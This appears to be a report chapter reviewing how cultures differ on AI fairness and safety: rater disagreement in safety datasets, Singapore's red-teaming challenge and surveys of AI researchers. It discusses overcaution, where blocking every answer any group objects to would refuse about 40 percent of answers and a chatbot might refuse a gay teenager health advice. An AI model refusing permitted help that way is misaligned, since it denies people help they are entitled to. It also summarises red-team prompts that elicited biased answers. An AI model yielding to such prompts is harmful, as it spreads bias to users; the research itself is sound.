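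People with a meritocratic view accept inequality that comes from merit but not inequality that comes from luck. Libertarians, in the economists' sense, accept both, and egalitarians accept neither. The meritocratic view was most common in Western countries, and countries disagreed mainly about whether inequality due to luck is fair. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?* (2026) reports that most people in China and India opposed redistributing money that someone had gained by chance.

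These views could affect what people consider fair treatment by AI. Suppose a delivery company's system happens to send one courier to busier streets, so that the courier earns more than an equally hard-working colleague. A meritocrat would want the company to correct this, while a libertarian might not. However, the experiment was about two individuals, not groups with a history of discrimination. Someone who lets a lottery winner keep the money may still object to a system that rejects people because of their caste.

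Fairness principles also vary within countries. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) reports that richer people are more meritocratic than poorer people in the same country. People also disagree about whether inequality comes from luck or performance, so two meritocrats can judge the same salary gap differently.

### Different groups or different principles

People can appear to disagree about principles when they actually disagree about groups. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 people, one about hiring and one about bail. Participants of every political leaning and race approved of an algorithm that treated all groups alike and condemned one that favoured privileged groups.

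Participants disagreed about an algorithm that favoured historically marginalised groups. For hiring, liberals rated it as highly as the equal one, while conservatives considered it as unfair as the one that favoured the privileged. For bail, racial minorities approved of it, but the dominant racial group didn't. Lima and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to different beliefs about who, if anyone, is marginalised. Telling participants that hiring or bail decisions had been unjust did not change their opinions.

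The same could happen between countries. An American who has never heard of caste discrimination might reject a quota for Dalits but support extra help for black applicants. An Indian might do the reverse, even if both believe society should compensate groups it has mistreated.

The evidence that countries have different disadvantaged groups is much stronger than the evidence that they hold different principles of fairness for AI. Caste affects Indians' lives regardless of what survey respondents think of demographic parity, and Sambasivan's and Asiedu's teams draw on laws, population data and documented discrimination as well as interviews. The main comparison of principles for AI covers four countries and excluded more than 60 percent of its participants because they failed a comprehension test. Work by Almås and colleagues makes it likely that some principles differ between countries,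 but nobody has yet shown that those differences extend to judgments of AI.

To learn why Indians and Americans differ over reserved places in hiring, researchers could describe the same hiring system to both, once with castes and once with races, and explain each group's history. If Indians supported reserved places in both versions and Americans in neither, the two countries would differ in principle. If people in each country supported them only for the group they already knew to be disadvantaged, the countries would differ mainly in whom they recognise as victims of injustice.

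## How people from different cultures judge whether AI output is safe

Developers pay raters to label a sample of chatbot answers as safe or unsafe. They often merge the labels for each answer by majority vote, then use the results to train a model or to test a finished one. A model trained on these labels learns what those particular raters considered harmful.

Suppose 100 people rate an answer. Nine of the 90 raters from culture A flag it as unsafe, and so do eight of the 10 from culture B. Only 17 of the 100 raters object, so the developer labels the answer safe. A model trained on that label may then give the answer to many people in culture B, most of whom would consider it unsafe.

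Recruiting 50 people from each culture wouldn't change the label. Of the 100 raters, 5 + 40 = 45 would flag the answer, and a majority would flag it only if more than 57 percent of the raters came from culture B. To notice the disagreement, the developer has to count the two groups separately, which requires a record of where the raters come from.

### Whose judgments researchers collect

Few safety datasets report both the raters' countries and demographic details such as age and gender. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 candidate records and found eight such datasets.

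Most safety research also covers only English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 at a leading group of language technology conferences, and discarded the 28 percent that weren't about language model safety. English-only papers outnumbered the others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. The gap grew mostly because the whole field did, since papers that covered another language made up 24 percent of the total in 2023 and 23 percent in 2024. Chinese came second, with about a tenth as many papers as English. Half of the English-only papers didn't name the language they studied, as if their results applied to every language.

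An average over many languages can hide a serious failure in one of them. Yong and colleagues reanalysed older test results in which the model Vicuna scored 69 out of 100 for harmlessness on average but only 18 in Bengali. They recommend reporting a model's worst score as well as its average.

People who share a language can still disagree about what is harmful, so translation alone wouldn't solve the problem. In Southeast Asia, for example, "banana" can be an insult for someone of Asian descent who has adopted Western values, but a rater elsewhere may think the same English sentence is only about fruit.

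### How much a rater's culture matters

Saakyan and colleagues used their eight datasets to test whether culture affects ratings beyond age, gender and ethnicity. They assigned raters to cultural zones on the Inglehart–Welzel map, usually by country of birth if they knew it. For ratings on a scale, their model is

*H*ᵢⱼ = *β*₀ + *β*_C·*C*ᵢ + *β*_E·*E*ᵢ + *β*_A·*A*ᵢ + *β*_G·*G*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ.

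*H*ᵢⱼ is the harmfulness rating that rater *i* gives to item *j*, and *β*₀ is the starting level for a reference group, such as young men from English-speaking countries. *C*ᵢ, *E*ᵢ, *A*ᵢ and *G*ᵢ record the rater's cultural zone, ethnicity, age group and gender, and the *β* in front of each is how much belonging to a category raises or lowers the rating. The term *u*ᵢ is how strict or lenient this rater is compared with others of the same background, *v*ⱼ is how harmful raters in general find the item, and *ε*ᵢⱼ is whatever remains. For yes/no labels, the same kind of sum predicts the log-odds of "unsafe".

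The model is called multilevel because it separates differences between raters from differences between items. Without *u*ᵢ, the model could count 100 ratings from one very strict Brazilian as 100 independent pieces of evidence about Brazil.

Adding the zone term to the model improved its fit by more than chance would explain in six of the eight datasets. The table shows how much the term reduced the variance of *u*ᵢ, the differences between raters that age, gender and ethnicity did not explain.

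| Dataset | What people rated | Reduction in unexplained differences between raters | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI images | 18.5% | Yes |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 6.5% | Yes |
| D3 | Offensive text | 4.8% | Yes |
| Severity | Harmful topics online | 3.2% | Yes |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 2.1% | No |
| CREHate | Hate speech | 1.1% | Yes |
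| PRISM | Chatbot conversations | 1.1% | Yes |
| DIVE | AI images | None | No |

The average reduction is 4.6 percent, or 2.7 percent without CulturalFrames. CulturalFrames and D3 didn't record ethnicity, so some of the apparent effect of culture in those datasets may be due to ethnicity. Only four of the datasets are about AI output, and culture made a significant difference in three of them. In the fourth, DIVE, all the raters lived in Britain or the United States, and the apparent effect of their birthplace disappeared once the model included demographics.

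D3, the largest dataset, has about 4,300 raters in 21 countries. After adjustment for age and gender, raters in the African-Islamic zone scored the same text 0.30 points more offensive than raters in English-speaking countries, and raters in the Confucian zone scored it 0.18 points less offensive. The gap between women and men was smaller, at 0.07 points.

The 0.48-point gap between the African-Islamic and Confucian zones is about three-quarters of the standard deviation of individual strictness, *u*ᵢ. If strictness follows a bell curve, a random rater from the African-Islamic zone would be stricter than a random rater from the Confucian zone about 70 percent of the time. Zone, age and gender together explained only about 1 percent of the variation in ratings. Individual strictness explained about 21 percent, and most of the rest came from the items and from how each rater reacted to particular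 items. Culture therefore helps predict the average rating of a large group, but it barely helps predict a single label.

D3 was also the only dataset in which the effects of age and gender clearly differed between zones. Women in English-speaking countries rated text 0.26 points more offensive than men did, while women in the Confucian zone rated it 0.28 points less offensive. A developer who learns from American raters that women are stricter could wrongly expect the same in East Asia.

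### Items that only one group considers unsafe

Small average differences can still change the label on some items. To count such items, Saakyan and colleagues divided the map into four quadrants, such as the one that combines traditional and survival values. They called an item culturally sensitive if the majority in exactly one quadrant would probably consider it unsafe.

Suppose *k* of the *n* raters from quadrant *q* flag an item. From these votes, the researchers estimated the probability *H*_q that more than half of all such people would flag it. The score for that quadrant is then

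*S*_q = *H*_q × the product of (1 − *H*_r) over every other quadrant *r* with enough raters.

An item counts as culturally sensitive if one quadrant's score is above 0.5. One D3 comment, for example, asked how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church would need to "wise up". All five raters with traditional and self-expression values flagged it, but none of the eight with secular and self-expression values did. Those votes give an *H* of 0.98 for the traditional group and 0.002 for the secular one, so *S* is about 0.98.

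By this measure, about 10 percent of items were culturally sensitive. The rate was 11 to 14 percent in the four large datasets where the researchers could compare quadrants, and 3 percent in Severity. The 10 percent figure is a share of all the items they could compare, although Saakyan and colleagues sometimes describe it as the share of unsafe items that developers would miss.

The estimate depends heavily on the cutoff for *S*. It falls to 3.4 percent if *S* has to exceed 0.7 and to 0.4 percent if it has to exceed 0.9. Small groups also create false disagreements, and the method accepts quadrants with only three raters. If a third of people in each of two quadrants would flag an item, the method would still call it culturally sensitive about 19 percent of the time with three raters from each. The large datasets averaged 26 to 52 raters per item, so chance usually matters less in them.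 Still, DIVE had the highest rate of culturally sensitive items (13.9 percent), although zone had no detectable effect in that dataset beyond demographics. Either its raters disagreed about different images in ways that cancelled out on average, or many of those items were classed as sensitive by chance.

When two cultural groups were compared, neither was always stricter. In DICES-990, which compares Indians with Americans, the Indian group alone considered 107 conversations unsafe, and the American group alone considered another 23 unsafe. In CREHate, 11 of 15 raters with secular and self-expression values flagged a post praising Uganda for "fighting back" against homosexuality, compared with one of five raters with secular and survival values.

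### English dialogues relabelled in Nigeria and India

Ratings alone don't show why people disagree, so Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar, in *DIASAFETY-CC*, asked raters for their reasons. Three people from Nigeria and three from India relabelled 1,095 short English dialogues from an existing dataset, which the researchers say was originally labelled by Western raters. The number labelled unsafe rose from 501 to 959.

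Part of the increase comes from the voting rule, which counted a three-to-three tie among the six raters as unsafe. But the majority of raters in both countries labelled 73 percent of the dialogues unsafe, compared with 46 percent in the original dataset, so the rule can't explain the whole increase.

The raters' reasons show that many of them expected the chatbot to correct the user. In one dialogue, a user claimed that the police execute every black person they see, and the bot called this "a genius argument". The original label was "safe", but all six new raters objected that the bot had endorsed or amplified a harmful statement. Raters also flagged replies that ignored a user's swearing, because they took ignoring it as agreement. Someone who judges only the bot's own words could reasonably call the same replies safe.

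The raters were also stricter about medical advice. Under their labels, 81 percent of the dialogues in the category for unauthorised expertise were unsafe, compared with 36 percent under the original labels. However, software produced most of the original labels in that category, and people checked only a sample. The gap may therefore reflect differences between people and a classifier as much as differences between Westerners and the Nigerian and Indian raters.

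Disagreement within a country was also large. Ajayi and colleagues measured it with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.42 for the Indians, 0.32 for all six raters together and 0.19 for the Nigerians, who therefore agreed with each other less than the whole group did. All six were unpaid volunteers with university degrees, and four lived outside their country of birth. A stronger test would use the same form with new groups of Americans, Nigerians and Indians, each large enough to measure disagreement within a country.

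### Local norms, laws and testers

*SAFEWORLD* (Yin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) records what people in 50 countries consider acceptable and tests whether models take it into account. It defines cultural safety as respect for social norms and legal safety as compliance with local law. If a user wants to give a Chinese friend a green hat, the model should warn that the gift is offensive in China. If a user wants to take an 18-year-old to a pub in New York, the model should mention the legal drinking age.

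Each of the 2,775 test questions calls for one of four responses: pointing out a specific norm or law, listing several places where an action would cause trouble, declining to answer, or simply helping. Without questions of the last kind, a model could do well by warning about everything. In 2024, GPT-4-turbo gave the expected kind of response only 28 percent of the time, hardly better than picking one of the four at random. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on similar questions reached 73 percent.

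GPT-4-turbo also drafted the norms and laws, which other software and then local people checked. Even laws are hard to summarise correctly this way. In India, the states make the laws on cow slaughter and there is no national ban, but Yin and colleagues write that national law prohibits it and that some states allow it. A list of norms also gives each country or region a single answer, even where its raters might have disagreed.

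Singapore's government asked local experts to decide what counts as harm. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*, from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes an exercise the agency ran with the organisation Humane Intelligence in late 2024. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Fifty-four experts from nine Asian countries, including China, India, Japan and Indonesia, tested four models in English and their own languages, and more than 300 people took part online.

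Before testing, the experts chose the three kinds of bias that mattered most in their country. Malaysian and Singaporean experts chose ethnicity, religion and social class, while Chinese experts chose gender, national identity and region. The Indian experts' choices included caste, and the South Korean experts' choices included physical appearance.

The experts then wrote as ordinary users, without trying to trick the models, and collected 1,335 biased answers. One message was enough in 86 percent of these cases. Flattering questions, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, worked especially well.

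Sixty-nine percent of the biased answers came from prompts in regional languages and 31 percent from English ones. This suggests weaker safeguards outside English, but IMDA acknowledges that the testers' language skills affected the result. Its summary also doesn't give the number of failed attempts in each language. The totals can't be used to rank countries either, because IMDA wanted each country's own expectations to set the threshold for harm. The 2026 challenge expanded to 14 countries but tested for data leaks instead of cultural bias, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026).

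### Remedies and what they cost

Saakyan and colleagues recommend recruiting raters by cultural quadrant as well as by age, gender and ethnicity. Governments could help find them. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which uses Singapore's exercise as a case study, argues that public bodies can draw testers from a whole country or region.

But diverse raters are expensive. Estimating one group's rate of objection to within 10 percentage points takes nearly 100 people, so four groups would require almost 400 raters for every answer. Language models aren't yet a cheap substitute. Saakyan and colleagues asked four models to predict each quadrant's judgment. On D3, the only one of the three test datasets with all four quadrants, the models did no better overall than a program that always answers "unsafe". All four were small or inexpensive, so stronger models might do better.

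A model could instead pick out the items that most need diverse raters. The best model tested scored 0.72 on F1, a measure that combines the share of its picks that are right with the share of culturally sensitive items it finds. That is only slightly better than the 0.67 it would get by calling every item sensitive.

Reporting disagreement takes less work if the raters are already diverse. In the invented example, the developer would record "10 percent in culture A, 80 percent in culture B" instead of "safe". The drawback is privacy, since a dataset that lists each rater's birthplace, age, gender and ethnicity could identify the only rater from a small country.

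The developer must still decide what the model should do. Blocking every answer that any group considers unsafe would protect culture B, but if ten groups each objected independently to a random 5 percent of answers, the model would refuse to give about 40 percent of them. Saakyan and colleagues warn that always siding with the group that objects can lead to needless refusals and censorship.

Local thresholds avoid some of this. A safety filter typically gives each text a harm score and blocks texts that score above a threshold, which could be lower in one country than in another. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that a single fixed threshold gives poor results. But people within a country may also disagree, as the Nigerian raters did.

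### Whether a model should follow every local norm

Some local norms harm people. Ajayi and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement in their study to cultures that don't support abortion or same-sex relationships. If a developer treated those views as a safety standard, a chatbot might refuse to give a gay teenager health advice, and the developer would count the refusal as a success. Defining safety as compliance with the law has the same problem in a country that bans criticism of its president.

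Consulting local experts doesn't necessarily protect minorities. None of the nine groups in Singapore's challenge put sexual orientation among its top three concerns, although Malaysian law punishes sex between men.

Keeping the current raters isn't neutral, however, because their norms then apply everywhere. A more defensible policy is for chatbots to inform people about a norm without enforcing it. A chatbot can tell a traveller that a green hat will offend a Chinese host, or that a country punishes homosexuality, without refusing to help or endorsing the norm. Neither this policy nor a setting that users can change helps people who want nobody to generate a sacred image.

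Someone must also decide which norms a model should only describe and which it should follow. Human rights treaties are a possible standard, but the many governments that signed them disagree about what they require on blasphemy, sexuality and political speech. If an American company settles those questions alone, people elsewhere can fairly object that they had no say, even when they agree with the result.

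## What AI researchers and practitioners in different countries prioritise

The people who build AI decide much of what a chatbot will and won't say, so their idea of safety has more influence than an ordinary citizen's. They might also agree across borders more than the public does, since a researcher in Beijing reads many of the same papers as one in Boston. The evidence partly supports this, as researchers educated in different regions rate many risks similarly but differ on surveillance, whom to trust and how soon human-level AI will arrive.

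### What worries researchers most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report what may be the largest survey of AI researchers so far. In summer 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers on an online archive. About 7.6 percent started the questionnaire and 5.3 percent finished it, and the analysis covers 4,260 people. Those who named the country they worked in listed 92, most often the United States (25 percent), Britain (11 percent) and China (8 percent).

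O'Donovan and colleagues also asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 replies into 51 categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and the impact on jobs (7.1 percent). Only 3.4 percent named existential risk, which the team presents as a corrective to the attention such risks get from the media and policymakers.

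The low figure for existential risk depends partly on how the replies were categorised. Adding the separate categories for alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0 percent) and human disempowerment (1.0 percent) raises it to as much as 10.4 percent, almost level with malicious use. But nearly a quarter of replies mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so if these categories were also combined, concerns about how people use AI would still be well ahead.

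The question also records only a person's greatest worry. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked researchers in autumn 2023 for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Depending on the wording, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents put the probability at 10 percent or more. Someone who gives that answer may still worry more about misinformation, because it is already happening.

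O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for such probabilities treats researchers as forecasters and hides their uncertainty. Yet the two teams' findings on misinformation agree. Of the 11 possible problems Grace and colleagues listed, false information ranked first, with 86 percent of researchers saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Because the teams used different methods, their agreement is fairly good evidence that misinformation is a common worry in the field.

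### Researchers compared with the public

Researchers and the public seem to agree more about AI's harms than about its benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers questions that Britain's Office for National Statistics had put to the public in 2023. Both groups most often chose the same three harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's next most common concern was worse customer service, while the researchers' was people having less contact with each other.

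Thirty-six percent of the British public thought AI could not improve people's lives, compared with less than 1 percent of researchers. Twenty-eight percent of the public thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 9 percent of researchers.

This compares researchers from around the world with the public in Britain only. The team found that researchers in Britain did not differ markedly from the rest on any major issue, which makes the comparison more reliable for Britain. The comparison doesn't show that Indian or Chinese researchers agree with the public in their own countries, whose views of AI are quite different from British ones.

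The survey is also a poor basis for comparing researchers by country. The paper gives some results by gender (8 percent of women named bias as their main worry, compared with 4 percent of men), but none by country apart from the British check. About 300 respondents worked in China, enough for a rough comparison with the United States on simple questions. But if 3.4 percent of them named existential risk, that would be only ten people. The questionnaire was only in English, so respondents in China did not have to interpret the ambiguous word *anquan* (安全).

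### When researchers expect human-level AI

The best-known regional difference is in when researchers expect human-level AI. Katja Grace has led several surveys of AI researchers for AI Impacts, a research organisation in California. AI Impacts defines human-level AI as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers who expect this soon have more reason to work on loss of control now.

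*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey in which researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected an even chance of human-level AI within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. The two countries with the most respondents were even further apart, at 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. The regional gap remained after the team adjusted for citations, seniority, gender and the wording of the question.

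Later surveys found smaller or less certain gaps.

| Survey | Responses about timing | Difference by region of undergraduate study |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Up to 352 | Asia 30 years, North America 74 years |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 289 | Asia 49% shorter than North America, but not significant in the fuller analysis |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,714 | Asia 11 years earlier than all other regions combined |

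A team led by the political scientist Baobao Zhang conducted the 2019 survey. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) found a clear regional gap when they considered only demographic characteristics. When they also included features of the survey, only the wording of the question made a significant difference.

The fall in the gap between regional forecasts from 44 years to 11 in the AI Impacts surveys exaggerates how much the regions converged. The 2016 figure compares Asia with North America, while the 2023 figure compares Asia with everyone else, including Europeans, whose estimates were between the two in 2016. Shorter forecasts overall also left less room for a gap. In 2016 researchers expected an even chance of human-level AI within 45 years, and in 2023 they expected it within 24.

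The wording of a survey question can affect researchers' forecasts more than their region does. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked half the researchers how many years it would take for human-level AI to become 50 percent likely, and the other half how likely it was after a fixed number of years. Answers to the first question put the 50 percent point 17 years away, and answers to the second put it 34 years away. That 17-year difference is larger than the 11-year gap between regions.

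Asian-educated researchers expected faster progress than North American-educated researchers for some jobs but not others. In 2016, both groups expected AI to be able to replace truck drivers in about ten years. The Asian-educated group expected it to be able to replace shop assistants in 10 years and surgeons in 31, while the North American-educated group expected this to take 20 and 41 years. If the Asian-educated researchers had expected faster progress in general, their estimate for truck drivers would probably have been shorter too.

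All these dates are now old. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026, a panel of experts and successful forecasters expected AI to have a greater impact than they had expected in mid-2025. The regional gap may have changed as well.

### How researchers rate the risks

Researchers who expect human-level AI sooner are not necessarily more pessimistic about it. In the 2023 survey, Asian-educated researchers gave a median probability of 15 percent to an "extremely good" outcome from human-level AI, compared with 10 percent among North American-educated researchers. Both groups gave a median of 5 percent to an "extremely bad" outcome. But when the question was specifically about extinction, the Asian median was 10 percent, while the North American and European medians were both 5 percent.

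The gap between 5 and 10 percent may be smaller than it looks. People tend to give round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 if the share answering 5 or less falls from 51 percent to 49. The result is still evidence against the idea that Asian researchers dismiss catastrophic risk. It contrasts with the 2024 survey at two leading Chinese universities, where 64 percent of students disagreed that AI might threaten humanity's existence. But "Asia" here includes India, Japan and South Korea, and published researchers have probably thought about the question more than most students.

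The most useful comparison of views on particular risks comes from a 2019 survey of authors at two leading conferences, reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021). Respondents rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage 13 issues, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important). The table shows their ratings for six issues, grouped by where they had been undergraduates.

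| Issue | China | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of self-driving cars | 2.69 | 2.62 | 2.39 |
| Critical failures, such as a regional power cut | 2.58 | 2.57 | 2.50 |
| AI that is safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values | 2.53 | 2.19 | 2.23 |
| Bias in criminal justice | 2.39 | 2.69 | 2.61 |
| US–China competition over AI | 2.26 | 1.90 | 1.59 |
| Surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties | 2.10 | 2.50 | 2.81 |

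The top issue was self-driving cars for researchers educated in China, criminal justice for those educated in the United States and surveillance for those educated in Europe. The Chinese-educated researchers put surveillance last of the 13 issues, and the gap between them and the European-educated researchers on this issue is too large to be easily explained by chance. Most of the other differences are less certain, because each figure comes from only 17 to 47 people.

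Even the result on surveillance calls for caution. When students at the two Chinese universities were asked in 2024 to rank the risks of AI, they put surveillance first more often than any other risk. The surveys could differ because they asked different questions, took place five years apart or reached different kinds of people.

After adjusting for workplace and other characteristics, Zhang and colleagues found that men rated the overall importance of the issues 0.28 points lower than women did, and that the country where researchers had studied made no clear difference.

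The researchers differed more sharply in whom they trusted to shape AI in the public interest. On a similar scale from 0 to 3, Chinese-educated researchers rated their trust in the Chinese government at 1.30, while American-educated researchers rated theirs at 0.14. Yet the Chinese-educated group trusted Western technology companies slightly more than Chinese ones. Both groups trusted an international research organisation, similar to the physics laboratory CERN, more than either government or any company. They might therefore support the same international body even if they disagree about each other's governments.

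### Support for safety research

In 2016, 48 percent of researchers wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. The share was 68 percent in Zhang's 2019 survey and 70 percent in 2023. Grace and colleagues don't break down their 2023 figure by region, so we can't tell from it whether researchers in different countries agree.

It is also hard to tell how much researchers' opinions of AI safety research changed between 2016 and 2019, because the surveys defined it differently. Grace and colleagues described it as work mainly aimed at reducing AI's risks, including long-term risks to human existence. Zhang and colleagues described it as making AI more robust, more trustworthy and better at following its operator's intentions. A researcher who cares about reliable software but doubts that AI could destroy humanity might find the second definition easier to support.

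In international research, supplying a definition helps everyone answer the same question, but it also hides what respondents themselves would have meant by safety. A Chinese researcher who normally counts political content as part of *anquan* would leave it out when answering either question. These surveys can therefore show that experts agree about a stated goal, but not that they share one idea of safety.

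### Awareness and incentives among Chinese researchers

In 2019, Chinese-educated researchers were less familiar with AI safety research than American-educated ones, averaging 1.98 (42 people) compared with 2.48 (56 people) on a scale from 0 to 4. But the Chinese-educated group gave safe and aligned AI a higher rating (see the table above), which suggests that people can consider safety important without knowing the research field of that name.

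Most of this evidence comes from researchers who work outside China. Zhang and colleagues asked only respondents working in the United States or China about the American and Chinese militaries, and 10 of the 126 ratings came from people working in China. Researchers who studied in Beijing and now work in California may think differently from former classmates who stayed in China, either because moving changed their views or because they already differed in ways that led them to move.

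Evidence from inside companies is limited too. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners, the engineers, designers and managers who build AI products. Several found that technically trained practitioners in Asia were enthusiastic about progress and played down ethics, often because their organisations put innovation first. An engineer whose promotion depends on launching products has little reason to delay one for extra tests, whatever they believe.

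Chinese law creates a different incentive. A company can't launch a chatbot that fails the regulator's standards, so it has a strong commercial reason to pay people to work on the risks those standards list, including political content. This follows from the rules, but Chinese researchers haven't reported it in these surveys, so it doesn't show what they would work on if they were free to choose.

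### What practitioners put first

Privacy is the closest thing to a shared priority among practitioners. Deng and colleagues found four surveys that compared different principles, and privacy came first in all of them. Fairness and transparency ranked fairly high in two of the surveys, but below principles such as reliability and safety in the other two.

Law is a likely reason privacy ranks first. Practitioners in several European countries said they had learned about privacy and security through the EU's data protection law, and Australians often mentioned their government's ethical principles for AI. In the United States and Britain, many people first heard about responsible AI from company policies or public debate.

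Workplace traditions also affect what practitioners prioritise. In one German study, practitioners described how works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees within a company, had helped make ethical rules part of ordinary business. Norwegian practitioners stressed giving users a voice in design, which fits their country's tradition of involving workers and users when companies develop technology.

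A 2023 study in the review compared American and Chinese practitioners. The Americans worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while the Chinese were more optimistic and saw it as a way to reduce income gaps between regions. Deng and colleagues describe the Chinese view as low awareness of responsible AI. That seems too harsh. The Chinese practitioners may have been too confident that the technology would help, but wanting poorer regions to catch up is also a concern about fairness.

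Practitioners' priorities can also differ from the public's. Another study in the review compared AI practitioners with a representative sample of Americans and found that the practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance, while the public leaned more towards safety and privacy. This complicates the agreement that O'Donovan and colleagues found, though one study asked about harms and the other about principles.

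### Who is missing

Africa and Latin America barely appear in these surveys. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of about 540 AI researchers, included one person living in Africa and five in South America. In 2016, Grace and colleagues had so few respondents from Africa, South America, Oceania and the Middle East that they combined them as "other regions". O'Donovan and colleagues had 714 respondents in 47 low- and middle-income countries, but 60 percent of them worked in China or India, which leaves an average of about six people in each of the other 45.

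Asia looks well represented only if researchers are counted by where they come from. In the 2025 survey, 49 percent of researchers came from Asia but only 18 percent lived there, so more than 60 percent of those from Asia must have lived elsewhere. Only nine of the 161 practitioner studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included anyone from Asia.

Surveys that recruit authors from major conferences favour people who publish in English and work on problems that reviewers find interesting. They miss most engineers who adapt existing models for a local bank or hospital. They probably also make countries look more alike, because everyone in the sample has met the same standards.

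Some authors are then less likely to reply. Grace and colleagues paid respondents $50 or an equivalent reward in 2023, and 15 percent of those they reached took part. People working in industry were only 61 percent as likely to respond as the average author, a response rate of about 9 percent. People in Asia were 84 percent as likely, a rate of about 13 percent. The team found no sign of a large bias, but it could compare respondents with non-respondents only on public information such as gender, region and citations, not on their opinions.

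Researchers outside the main centres of AI may have different worries. When Asiedu and colleagues interviewed experts on health AI in Africa, some raised their countries' dependence on foreign money and technology. None of the 51 categories in O'Donovan's survey is specifically about such dependence.

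## Why attitudes to AI differ between countries

Economists, pollsters and psychologists have proposed many causes for the differences in public attitudes to AI, including wages and comics about robots. A good explanation has to fit both the general pattern, in which people in poorer countries are more hopeful, and its exceptions.

### Income and jobs

Income looks like the strongest candidate for explaining why attitudes differ. According to Economics Observatory, Ipsos polling for Stanford's 2025 AI Index found that respondents generally expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI in every country with an income per person below about $36,000. That figure is adjusted for local prices and is roughly the level of Malaysia or Chile.

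Economics Observatory also describes a study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries, which found that workers in more developed countries were less optimistic about AI's effect on the economy. The researchers suggest that people in poorer countries see AI as a way to modernise industry and make up for missing skills, while people in richer ones see it as a replacement for workers. Workers in rich countries also know more about information technology, including its dangers. Earlier machines mostly replaced factory workers, but generative AI automates service tasks, which are more common in rich countries. These explanations are hard to test, and the link with development is consistent with all of them.

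There is better evidence that jobs in rich countries are more exposed to AI, meaning that AI can do more of the tasks involved. *Workers’ exposure to AI across development stages* (2025) estimates exposure in 108 countries. Workers in low-income countries are about 0.8 standard deviations less exposed than those in high-income countries, where the standard deviation is that of exposure among American workers. Most of the gap arises because people in the same occupation do different tasks. For example, clerks may spend the day writing reports on a computer in one country and serving people at a counter in another.

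But exposure to AI can increase worry without reducing hope. *What is Work For?* (2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in four democracies. The Indian respondents were optimistic about AI, yet 27 percent named AI-enabled automation as the greatest threat to their careers over the next decade. Seventy-seven percent of the Indian sample had a university degree, compared with less than half of each other country's sample, so these were probably some of the most exposed workers in India. According to HR Leader, the payroll company ADP also found that workers in its most optimistic markets were more afraid of being replaced. That result could also occur if workers in those markets were more inclined to agree with survey statements in general.

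Inequality may matter as well as average income. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares 37 countries using the Melbourne researchers' data on whether people think AI's benefits exceed its risks. Optimism correlated at −0.44 with senior professionals' salaries and at +0.64 with the ratio of junior professionals' salaries to the minimum wage. The proposed reason is that AI could let less skilled people do well-paid work, as satellite navigation let people drive for a living without memorising the streets. However, this explanation requires people to expect AI to reduce inequality, and Pew found that in all 37 countries in its survey, more people expected AI to increase inequality than to reduce it.

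### Rich countries that disagree

Singapore is one of the richest countries in the world and also one of the most optimistic about AI, so income can't be the whole explanation. However, a single small country could be a special case.

In August 2025 a YouGov poll of nine rich Western countries found that people in the four English-speaking countries were consistently more negative about AI than people in the five continental European ones.

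| | Australia, Britain, Canada, US | Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI's drawbacks to outweigh its benefits | 31–36% | 14–27% |
| Workers worried about AI's effect on their future career | 33–36% | 21–28% |
| The same worry among people aged 18 to 29 | 40–49% | 23–38% |

In the four English-speaking countries, 25 to 28 percent of people expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI, compared with 49 percent of Spaniards and 42 percent of Danes. Income could explain the gap with Spain, which is poorer than all four, but not the gap with Denmark, which is richer than Britain.

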